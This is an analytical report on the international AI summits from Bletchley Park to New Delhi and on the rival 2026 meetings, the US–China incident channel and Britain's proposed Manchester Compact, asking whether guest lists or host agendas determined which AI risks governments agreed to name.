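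The text had changed much more. Press reports in 2025 had said that Washington disliked the Paris statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "multilateral", "inclusive", "diversity", "environment", "sustainable", "climate" or "equity". It also renames two of India's own themes, changing "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" to "Access for Social Empowerment" and "Safe and Trusted AI" to "Secure and Trusted AI".

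No public evidence shows that American officials asked for these changes. Under India's national AI guidelines, regulators should "avoid compliance-heavy regimes", so a text without obligations also suited the host. But India wanted as many endorsements as possible and promoted the summit with the slogan "ALL INCLUSIVE", so it probably didn't remove the word "inclusion" by chance.

The United States also had something to gain from endorsing the declaration. In his speech, Kratsios offered other countries American chips, models and finance, which he presented as a route to "AI sovereignty", or national control over the technology. The declaration fitted that offer because it supported wider adoption of AI and respect for national sovereignty. India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on AI and semiconductor supply chains, during the summit, and this gave Washington another reason to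 support the host. Brookings suggested that the US endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration opposed binding rules.

Britain does not seem to have explained why it endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing the Paris one. Its objections in Paris were about global governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer about governance, and its section on security covers the security of AI systems in general without mentioning weapons or cyber attacks. Britain's stated objections therefore do not explain the change. A simpler explanation is that the United States was endorsing the New Delhi declaration too, which would support the view that Britain had partly followed Washington in Paris. This evidence is circumstantial, since Britain may also have wanted good relations with India.

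China did not need to change its position, because it had signed in Paris and the New Delhi text covered several of its priorities, including open-source AI, national sovereignty and wider access to the technology. It did lose the support for the UN's work on AI that it had obtained in the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration refers only to "existing international and other initiatives".

### Influence on the final text

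Most of the people in New Delhi arrived too late to affect the declaration's wording. On 10 February, six days before the summit opened, officials sent EU member states a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which is identical to the final version apart from small corrections. On 20 February, Vaishnaw said there was already "huge consensus" and that India was only trying to "maximize the number" of endorsing countries. The declaration came out a day later than expected, and India evidently used the time to collect endorsements.

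The speeches can still show whose preferences the text matched, because governments seldom change their positions in a week. The table draws on Kratsios's remarks, I-AIIG's account of Chen's speech, and Digital Watch's summary of the leaders' session, *Leaders' Plenary*.

| Government | Position in New Delhi | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Governance through the UN; limits on the dominance of a few technology companies | No mention of the UN or of corporate power |
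| Serbia | Ethical norms to balance the concentration of digital infrastructure | Absent |
| Guyana and Bolivia | Practical help for countries with little capacity | Voluntary platforms, training guides and shared tools |
| China | Carry out the UN resolution on building capacity | Skills and access are themes; the resolution does not appear |
| United States | No global governance; less attention to risk, climate and equity | No new rules or governing body; none of the three words appears |

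Brazil's experience is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that a Global South host gave other developing countries more say. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva attended in person and told the plenary that "when few control the algorithms and digital infrastructures", the result is "domination", not innovation. Dias (2026) noted in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that the declaration did not mention the UN or multilateralism, the two causes Brazil had come to defend. Lula was reportedly reluctant to endorse the text but eventually did. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist writing for CircleID, argued that by not addressing structural problems, the declaration helped to legitimise them.

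This was partly because Brazil and India wanted different things. Rafael Zanatta, who directs the Brazilian rights group Data Privacy Brasil and attended the summit, told Dias that Modi had pursued an industrial policy on minerals, chips, data centres and workforce training closely aligned with American interests. Brazil's own position was not entirely consistent. After the speech about domination, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and discussed attracting investment in data centres. As AI Now had warned, "the Global South" did not have one position for a host to represent.

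India's themes reflected concerns that richer hosts had treated as secondary, such as affordability and skills. The Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South*, an account of an online discussion with two Brazilian government officials, described the summit as a step towards a stronger voice for emerging economies. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an American company that audits AI systems, told TIME that no credible AI summit in the West would have had "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" as its tagline. These changes to the agenda were real, but because they came mainly from the host, they show that India gained influence and are weaker evidence that Rwanda or Bolivia did.

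AI Now's prediction about access and power was largely correct. The "Democratizing AI Resources" section is about making AI more affordable and does not address who owns the chips, cloud services and leading models.

Alanoca and Okolo went further and called the summit a case of corporate capture. They cited the writer Karen Hao's warning that companies were deciding what words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" meant. They argued that the main sessions had so few critics that claims such as Altman's remark that training a human also takes a lot of energy went unchallenged. The evidence that companies captured the debate is stronger than the evidence that they captured the declaration. Companies dominated the most visible day, and the declaration's preference for "industry-led voluntary measures" suited them, but nobody has shown that they helped to write it. The Indian and American governments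 had their own reasons to prefer light regulation.

Some developing countries gained more from meetings outside the main negotiations. India and Brazil signed a digital partnership that covers public infrastructure and language models, and agreed to cooperate on critical minerals. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, welcomed such agreements between developing countries but was more critical of the summit's wider approach to cooperation, which it thought promoted rapid deployment while avoiding questions of limits, responsibilities and remedies.

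## Summer to December 2026: rival meetings and Britain's plan for a G20 agreement

Over about six weeks in June and July 2026, governments discussed AI at a G7 summit in France, a meeting on supply chains in Washington, a UN dialogue in Geneva and a conference in Shanghai. China had attended all four AI summits by then and was now also issuing invitations as a host. Other governments had to decide which meetings to attend, how senior a representative to send and whose agreements to sign.

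### The G7 and Washington's partners

France hosted the G7 in Évian-les-Bains from 15 to 17 June and included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions. It also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral AI and several start-ups, and the leaders met technology executives over a working lunch. In the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) called the executives' invitation unprecedented.

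The leaders made several commitments about children, such as adapting a chatbot's language to the user's age and acting together against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also discussed supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Their texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima process on AI.

On 25 and 26 June the US State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, the supply-chain group that India had joined in February. Ten more partners joined, including the EU, Germany, Chile and Kazakhstan, which brought the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement favouring economic growth through AI.

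Anonymous participants in a discussion on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, said that the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 and that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they could go on using the leading American systems. If they were right, Washington could offer its partners access to those systems, which would be more valuable to them than a seat at a summit. But the same participants said that several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to obtain or too expensive, so restricting access could also drive partners away.

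### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. Over the previous six months the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

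This suggests that inviting every government pushes an agenda towards skills, computing power and access, as happened at New Delhi. The governments were ranking priorities, so they may still have cared about safety. The other groups may not have represented the public, because they had chosen to write in.

The United States took part at working level. Its speaker, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Strickland's rank alone is weak evidence of American disdain, since the EU also sent an official, Roberto Viola. Viola asked for a credible and independent scientific basis for policy and warned against a race to the bottom.

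A new UN scientific panel presented its first report at the session. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. They made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

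Several participants in the July discussion saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for Global South governments to influence how the world governs AI. Others found it too abstract.

That week in Geneva, China's state-linked academy CAICT also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. It made the offer at AI for Good, a separate conference run by the UN's telecoms agency. China was still not part of the international network of AI safety institutes.

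### Shanghai and China's new organisation

China held its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July, together with a high-level meeting on AI governance. Officials had announced more than 1,400 guests and 140 forums. In the most important diplomatic result, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization at the 2025 conference, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. The organization's headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

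China presents the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation and develop their own AI. The participants in the July discussion were doubtful, saying that it had no Western members and few African ones, and that its few high-level signatories were mostly large emerging economies. They described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and one suggestion was that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models. Twenty-nine governments signed up as founders, but their signatures don't show what China or the organisation will do for them.

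Adan had warned in 2023 that leaving countries out of early talks could encourage rival efforts. China's new organisation only partly fits that warning, because every AI summit host had invited China. But it was outside the testing group at Bletchley Park, the leaders' session in Seoul and the network of safety institutes, and American export controls still limited its access to chips. China therefore had reasons to want an organisation that other governments could not exclude it from.

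Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which created no obligations, far more than China's 29 signatories or the 35 countries behind the Pax Silica statement. Several participants feared that the two smaller groups together would encourage people to see AI governance as a choice between Washington and Beijing.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

While competing for partners, the American and Chinese governments also discussed AI with each other in September, during trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side, led by the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

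Xi then made a state visit to Washington in late September. He and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. They appear to have differed over what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. But the Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

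The Trump administration was careful to limit what the agreement meant. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

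The White House had promised the next exchange by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. The leaders met there on 19 November, during China's APEC summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

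Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This went beyond the AI summit declarations in one respect, because they cover only civil uses.

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it is a weaker source and did not explain what the guardrails were. It added that the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, as it had before Bletchley Park.

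The two leaders therefore discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place. There seems to be no public account of a separate session for officials, and the governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange.

### What a two-country channel leaves out

There is a good case for starting with these two governments. The UN panel estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If a developer loses control of a very advanced model, it will probably happen in one of those countries. A direct channel could also stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

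But the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Those terms don't require either government to warn anyone else. In late November a cyber attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. If the American and Chinese governments knew that a particular model was making such attacks easier, they could tell each other through the channel without telling Britain. Poorer countries with weaker cyber defences would be in a worse position.

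The channel also suits only some risks. An alert clearly makes sense if a model escapes its developer's control or helps with an attack, but discrimination, job losses and unequal access usually develop too slowly for one. Trump and Xi could discuss those problems in their wider dialogue on risks and benefits, but neither government has announced a role for unions, campaigners or the countries most affected.

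### The Manchester Compact

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December. In September he told reporters that Britain's expertise and its relationships with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He then told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and seek common global principles and standards, according to the Danish news report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026).

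Burnham gave more detail to the Liaison Committee of senior MPs on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the idea that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham feared that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling.

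The compact would have four principles, which the government calls guardrails. The table pairs each one with the closest earlier agreement involving China or the United States.

| Principle | Closest earlier agreement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Seoul ministers' statement on models that evade human oversight (2024) | Did not sign | Signed |
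| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Incident channel between the two governments (2026) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Testing statement at Bletchley Park (2023) | Not a participant | Agreed |
| The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Bletchley Declaration (2023), on misuse | Signed | Signed |

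The previous administration made the American agreements of 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to what Trump would accept. Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX", although Burnham said the president had acknowledged some of the risks.

Independent checks look like the hardest principle for China to accept, because it has never joined an international agreement on outside testing of frontier models. Yet Bessent's remarks suggest that both countries will at least compare methods. The United States also still runs voluntary tests of models at home. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release and ruled out compulsory licensing. Washington and Beijing might both accept a principle that lets each country appoint its own experts, but they would be much less likely to let British or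 other foreign officials examine their companies' unreleased models.

Britain will write the first version of the standards. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish details for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute also coordinates the testing network that excludes China. This could make Beijing suspicious of the draft, though China would still have nearly a year to ask for changes.

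The four principles do not mention discrimination, job losses or wider access to AI for developing countries. G20 members such as India and Brazil have asked for more help with access or more control over technology, and they may want something on these subjects in return for their support.

### Who has a seat at the G20

China is a member of the G20, so Burnham, unlike Sunak, does not have to decide whether to invite it. Britain also has to deal with Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, which are G20 members but were not among the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration.

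The African Union joined the G20 in 2023, which gives African countries a collective voice that they did not have at Bletchley Park. But Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which attended that summit, have no seats of their own. Neither do Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have important AI industries. G20 hosts usually invite guests as well as members, so Britain will still have a guest list for Manchester, though China, as a member, does not need to be on it.

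Washington excluded South Africa from the Miami summit, so G20 membership does not guarantee a seat. South Africa is the only member Washington is publicly known to have left out, and the precedent matters less for China while Trump and Xi are meeting regularly.

The United States also used its G20 presidency to argue against creating new bodies to govern AI. It asked members not to create any at a two-day G20 meeting on AI that it opened in North Carolina on 1 September (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, were to attend in person and Elon Musk by video. Canada indicated it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. China's embassy did not say whether China would attend.

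### Obstacles to an agreement

China could attend and still refuse to agree. *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a Chatham House article (Krasodomski, 2026), argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken a text. In 2023 Britain dealt with this problem by reserving the testing statement for a smaller group. A similar arrangement in Manchester would be easier to agree, but it would exclude some of the governments Burnham most needs.

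Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), a Greek summary of Politico's December analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements within the British government. It describes Burnham's aim as uniting rich countries around common standards. If he settled for a coalition of the willing, Britain would again have to decide whether to include China.

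Politico compared Burnham's plan with the work of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who rallied rich countries behind stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. That precedent is encouraging because it shows the G20 can respond to a common danger. But Brown's counterparts had already suffered losses, while Burnham is asking governments to restrict a valuable technology partly because of what it might do.

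The timetable is also tight. Burnham is due to host the leaders in Manchester in November 2027, according to Barker's 2026 article in The Week, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Barker thought the schedule could change dramatically because events had moved so quickly in Burnham's first four months in office.

British critics have concentrated on the government's own plans. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers now intend to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This could delay the law until Washington and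 Beijing agree.

There seems to have been no public campaign against working with China like the one in 2023. One reason may be that Britain did not give China its seat in the G20. Another may be that Trump is negotiating with Xi about AI, which makes it harder to argue that Britain is undermining its closest ally by working with China.

### Geneva in 2027

The next AI summit is due in Geneva in 2027. Little is public about whom Switzerland will invite or which risks it will put first. If the summit comes before the Manchester meeting, it could give Switzerland and other countries outside the G20 a chance to discuss Burnham's proposals.

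The Swiss government also helps to convene AI for Good, the UN agency's conference, so it has experience with large international meetings on AI. This is only weak evidence of what it plans for the summit.

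## How far the guest lists explain which risks were agreed on

The first four AI summits had different hosts and guests, and their main texts focused on different risks. The table compares them, using the Bletchley Declaration for 2023 and the ministers' statement for 2024.

| Summit | Governments present | Industry; academia and civil society | China signed | United States signed | Risks the text put first |
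|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | 40; 46 | Yes | Yes | Misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it |
| Seoul, 2024 | 28 by one count; 20 on the official list | 18; 9 | No | Yes | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
| Paris, 2025 | Exact number unknown; 58 signed | More than 1,000 people expected in total | Yes | No | Unequal access, market concentration, effects on work and energy use |
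| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 100; 87 endorsed the text on an early list, 90 on the Indian foreign ministry's later one | No comparable list | Yes | Yes | Unequal access; no severe risks |

The industry and civil society figures for the first two summits are counts of organisations on the UK government's lists, so they are not comparable with the Paris figure. The number of governments is also disputed. Velasco and colleagues wrote that Seoul brought together "the same 28 participants" as Bletchley Park. That total matches the 27 signatories plus China, but the countries at the two summits were not all the same.

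Severe risks appear in the first two texts but not in the last two, which have many more signatories. That fits the claim that guest lists determine which risks governments can name, but the host also changed each time. A guest list could matter in four ways. Each signatory might block wording it dislikes, or a small group might agree on more than a large one. The host might settle the agenda before the guests arrive, in which case the list would mainly affect who accepts that agenda. People left out might also set up their own meetings.

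### Signatories and wording

If a government can block wording, the subjects it dislikes should be missing from the texts it signs but appear in at least some of the others. State surveillance is the obvious subject for China, but no summit text mentions it, not even the two from smaller groups without China. Other governments also use AI in policing and intelligence, and may have been no more eager to discuss it.

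External testing of models fits the prediction better. Governments accepted a role in such testing in the testing statement and again in the Seoul ministers' statement, and China signed neither. The three declarations that China signed contain no such commitment.

The clearest case is the United States, which refused to sign the Paris statement, reportedly over words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable", but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains neither. India still kept a reference to AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources in the declaration, so American preferences may have affected the wording more than the substance.

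These two summits also suggest that a government's refusal to sign can change the text only if the host cares enough about getting its signature. France kept its wording and went without the American and British signatures. India wanted as many endorsements as possible, and both countries signed.

Most of this bargaining takes place before anyone travels. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all EU governments had approved the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit, in a written vote that opened on 5 February. They made up 27 of the 58 countries that signed. The New Delhi draft that the Council circulated on 10 February 2026 was labelled "revised", so an earlier version must have existed. Comparing the two might show what governments had asked India to change, but the earlier one does not seem to be public.

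A guest list is a poor guide to influence. Velasco and colleagues distinguish several levels of involvement, from attending and observing to negotiating and endorsing the final agreement. A small country may receive a finished draft a week before the summit, when officials from a large one have already commented on two versions, but both look the same on a guest list.

### Small groups

Velasco and colleagues expected small groups to reach concrete results more easily, and large groups to have more legitimacy but reach weaker agreements. If size were decisive, the smallest groups should have produced the most detailed texts.

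The guest lists explain what was agreed at Bletchley Park, at least on testing, but not what was agreed in Seoul. There, the ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley Park adopted a leaders' declaration that does not mention weapons or loss of control. A day later, a larger group of 27 countries described both risks in detail. Leaders often sign short statements of principle and leave technical matters to their ministers, so the attendees' rank may have mattered more than their number.

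The effect of a group's size is also hard to separate from the effect of China's absence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible institutions for governing frontier AI, describes the summits as having "twin tracks", a larger one that included China and a smaller one focused on American allies. No summit has produced a text from a small group that included China. The 16-member track on advanced AI that Velasco and colleagues proposed would produce one, which would allow a much better test of whether size or China's absence matters more.

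The nearest example so far comes from outside the summit series. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which no summit had achieved. This suggests that a very small group that includes China can make progress on dangerous AI.

### The host's agenda

Each host published its themes before the summit, and the final texts follow them closely. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023), published on 25 September, lists misuse and loss of control as the two categories of risk the summit would focus on. Officials added the list of confirmed guests only on 31 October. The Bletchley Declaration gives the same two risks as the main sources of risk from frontier AI.

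The dates make the case look slightly stronger than it is. Britain had been in formal talks with other governments since early September and had confirmed China's invitation on 19 September, so officials knew who many of the guests would be when they published the introduction, even if the public did not.

Later hosts had a similar influence. South Korea and Britain chose safety, innovation and inclusivity as the themes for the AI Seoul Summit, which became the three main headings of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). France's five themes are recognisable among the six priorities of the Paris statement, which also include sustainability. The New Delhi declaration has one section for each of India's seven themes.

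Velasco and colleagues noticed this before the Paris summit. They wrote that the focus of each meeting had "largely followed the host country's national priorities" rather than a consistent theme. They also thought the early summits had benefited from their hosts' expertise in the safety of advanced AI, and that later hosts might have less of it.

A guest's influence is most likely to show where a text departs from the host's plan, and there are a few such departures. India's theme of "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI" in the declaration, and the word "dangerous" disappeared from the British draft in October 2023. In Seoul, ministers wanted model-testing methods to take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe". A developing country may have asked for that, but inclusivity was one of the hosts' own themes, so the phrase could equally have come from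 them. All these changes are small compared with the differences between successive hosts' agendas.

A host's guest list can also affect later summits. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit day 1 and 2 programme* (2024), the ministers' session was for the 30 countries taking part in the International AI Safety Report, along with the EU and the UN. The Bletchley Park summit led to that report, so Britain's choices in 2023 may have affected who took part in Seoul six months later and what evidence they had.

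### Meetings set up by those left out

If exclusion leads to rival meetings, their organisers should be people who were not invited to the summits. Campaigners and researchers fit this description. Some held events around the Bletchley Park summit, and such gatherings had become more established by the time of New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo describe them as increasingly formal spaces for people who work on AI ethics and safety, and their examples include the Global South AI Research Colloquium and AI Safety Connect. Safety researchers had been well represented at Bletchley Park, but some now need side events because the official agenda has moved away from their subject.

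Governments fit the prediction less well. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. By then it had already been invited, and the smaller group had not yet met. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that around 40 states, mainly from the Global South, took part in workshops under the initiative, though China did not publish the full list. Around 100 states sent representatives to a related Group of Friends on building AI capacity. This attendance shows demand for such meetings, but not that exclusion created it.

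The United States was invited to every summit and still set up Pax Silica, its group on supply chains. Governments often start initiatives because they want to lead them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that governments also use the summits as a "hook" for their own announcements, as the United States did when it issued an executive order on AI just before Bletchley Park.

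Separate meetings could lead each group to discuss only the risks it already cares about, but so far there is little sign of this among experts. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August 2026, participants saw different forums converging on the same concerns, including disruption to jobs, biological threats and effects on people's autonomy. They attributed this partly to the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report. The two reports are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio led the first and co-chairs the panel behind the second. Still, the convergence suggests that governments had evidence on all these risks and chose to leave some of them out of their declarations.

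### The two Bletchley Park texts

Comparing the Bletchley Declaration with the testing statement is the best way to examine how participation affected what was agreed. Britain chaired both meetings at the same venue on consecutive days, but China joined only the declaration.

The phrase "national security" appears four times in the testing statement and nowhere in the declaration. Governments would probably be reluctant to discuss national security with a rival, so the guest list may explain this difference. The smaller group that agreed to the testing statement also made more specific promises about testing models and sharing the results.

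The declaration, which China signed, mentions catastrophic harm, misuse, biotechnology, disinformation, bias, privacy and human rights. The testing statement, which was agreed without China, mentions none of these and is more explicit only about national security. If China's presence had made it difficult to name risks, the testing statement should have been the more explicit of the two overall.

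The pair is therefore reasonable evidence that China's absence made it easier for governments to promise joint action, but poor evidence that its presence reduced the number of dangers they could name.

Even the first of these inferences has limits, because the two texts had different subjects. Sunak's session was always about testing, and its statement says it builds on the declaration, so participants did not need to repeat the risks they had agreed on the day before. According to Matt Clifford, Britain had always meant to keep the session for like-minded countries, so it probably chose the guests to suit the subject.

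Eighteen of the 28 countries that agreed to the declaration were missing from the testing statement. They included China, but also Switzerland, Spain and the Netherlands, which are not rivals of Britain. Spain and the Netherlands had some representation through the EU, but Switzerland had none.

The testing session also included ten companies, whereas only governments agreed to the declaration. Testing unreleased models requires the cooperation of the companies that own them, so the participation of OpenAI and Google may have done more to make the testing plan possible than China's exclusion did.

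It is also unclear whether China refused to join the testing statement or never had the chance. China had called for risk-based testing in its own initiative, so it did not oppose testing in principle, but it might have objected to a role for foreign governments.

China chose not to sign the Seoul ministers' statement, which also dealt with outside testing. This makes it somewhat more likely that China would have rejected the 2023 plan or asked for weaker wording. But the Seoul statement covered many other subjects, so China may have had other reasons for not signing.

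### The same guests, different risks

Some of those who doubted that China should be invited in 2023 feared that its presence would limit what the summit could discuss. Catastrophic harm was the subject Britain most wanted in the declaration, and it stayed in. Participants at the workshop that Garfinkel and Heim described had suggested that a baseline goal for the summit could be a shared statement treating extreme safety risks as a global priority. The declaration, which China signed, came close to that. China later signed the Paris and New Delhi texts, which do not mention catastrophic harm, so it has accepted both texts that include the subject and texts that leave it out.

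The disagreement in Paris had more to do with a change in the US government than with who attended. In 2023 the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, wanted governments to "consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and to vulnerable people. The paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) contrasts this with the position that her successor, JD Vance, took in 2025. The United States sent its vice-president both times, so the guest lists would not show this change.

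Another test is to look at the 18 countries that signed every text: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 they agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2024 they described weapons and loss of control in detail. They then accepted two texts that mention neither. Newly invited governments may have objected to the earlier language, but there is no public evidence that any did.

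African governments' own policies show a similar pattern. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policies and official statements in Africa, found that almost all of them emphasised development. Where governments discussed dangers, they focused on disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Morocco discussed the risks of advanced AI the most, while most others paid them little attention.

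In Seoul, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed detailed passages on weapons and loss of control, although these risks were not prominent in most African policies. They seem to have accepted the hosts' priorities. The New Delhi declaration suits African governments better because it is mainly about access and development, but it leaves out disinformation, privacy and bias, which they had raised at home. Morocco endorsed both the Paris and New Delhi texts, but neither visibly reflects its greater interest in advanced AI. If guests' priorities had determined which risks were agreed on, near-term dangers should have been much more prominent in New Delhi.

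### Limits of the host explanation

The host's agenda explains the differences between the four main texts better than the guest list does, but outside pressures influence hosts' choice of agenda. Alanoca and Okolo saw New Delhi as a continuation of Paris, with both summits moving away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions. France and India have different interests, so their move in the same direction within a year suggests that both were responding to something wider, probably including competition for investment and the new government in Washington.

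The renaming of the international network of AI safety institutes is similar evidence. The network's members dropped "safety" from its name after the British and American institutes had dropped it from theirs, and neither a new guest list nor a change of summit host can explain that.

Hosts may also choose a subject with particular guests in mind. Britain's narrow focus on frontier AI made it easier to defend inviting China, and India had a reason to avoid words that Washington disliked. In such cases a guest influences the agenda before seeing a draft, and the result looks like the host's own choice.

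The choice of risks can also determine the guest list. Velasco and colleagues warned that widening the agenda beyond advanced AI would raise questions about who should take part, and could shift attention from a few leading developers to a much larger group of technology companies. This fits Paris well, where France added work and culture to the agenda and expected more than a thousand people from business and civil society.

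People outside government have gained access much faster than influence. Hickok and colleagues found that the steering committee and working groups for Paris had a variable effect, and that all four summits kept civil society discussions separate from governments' decisions. This may be why campaigners' concerns reached the chair's summary in 2023 more easily than the declaration. Civil society groups could speak at the summits, but they did not sign the declarations, so a host could publish one without their agreement.

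The effects of the guest list and the subject will be difficult to separate as long as one government chooses both. For talks on advanced AI, Velasco and colleagues recommended instead that a committee of regular members set the agenda over several years and that three successive hosts coordinate their work. Membership would then matter much more than an invitation does now, because members would help choose the risks discussed. The proposal would also give leading AI companies a place in the core group, at least as observers. Two of the memo's many authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would probably benefit from such a place, though the memo notes that not every author agreed with every recommendation.
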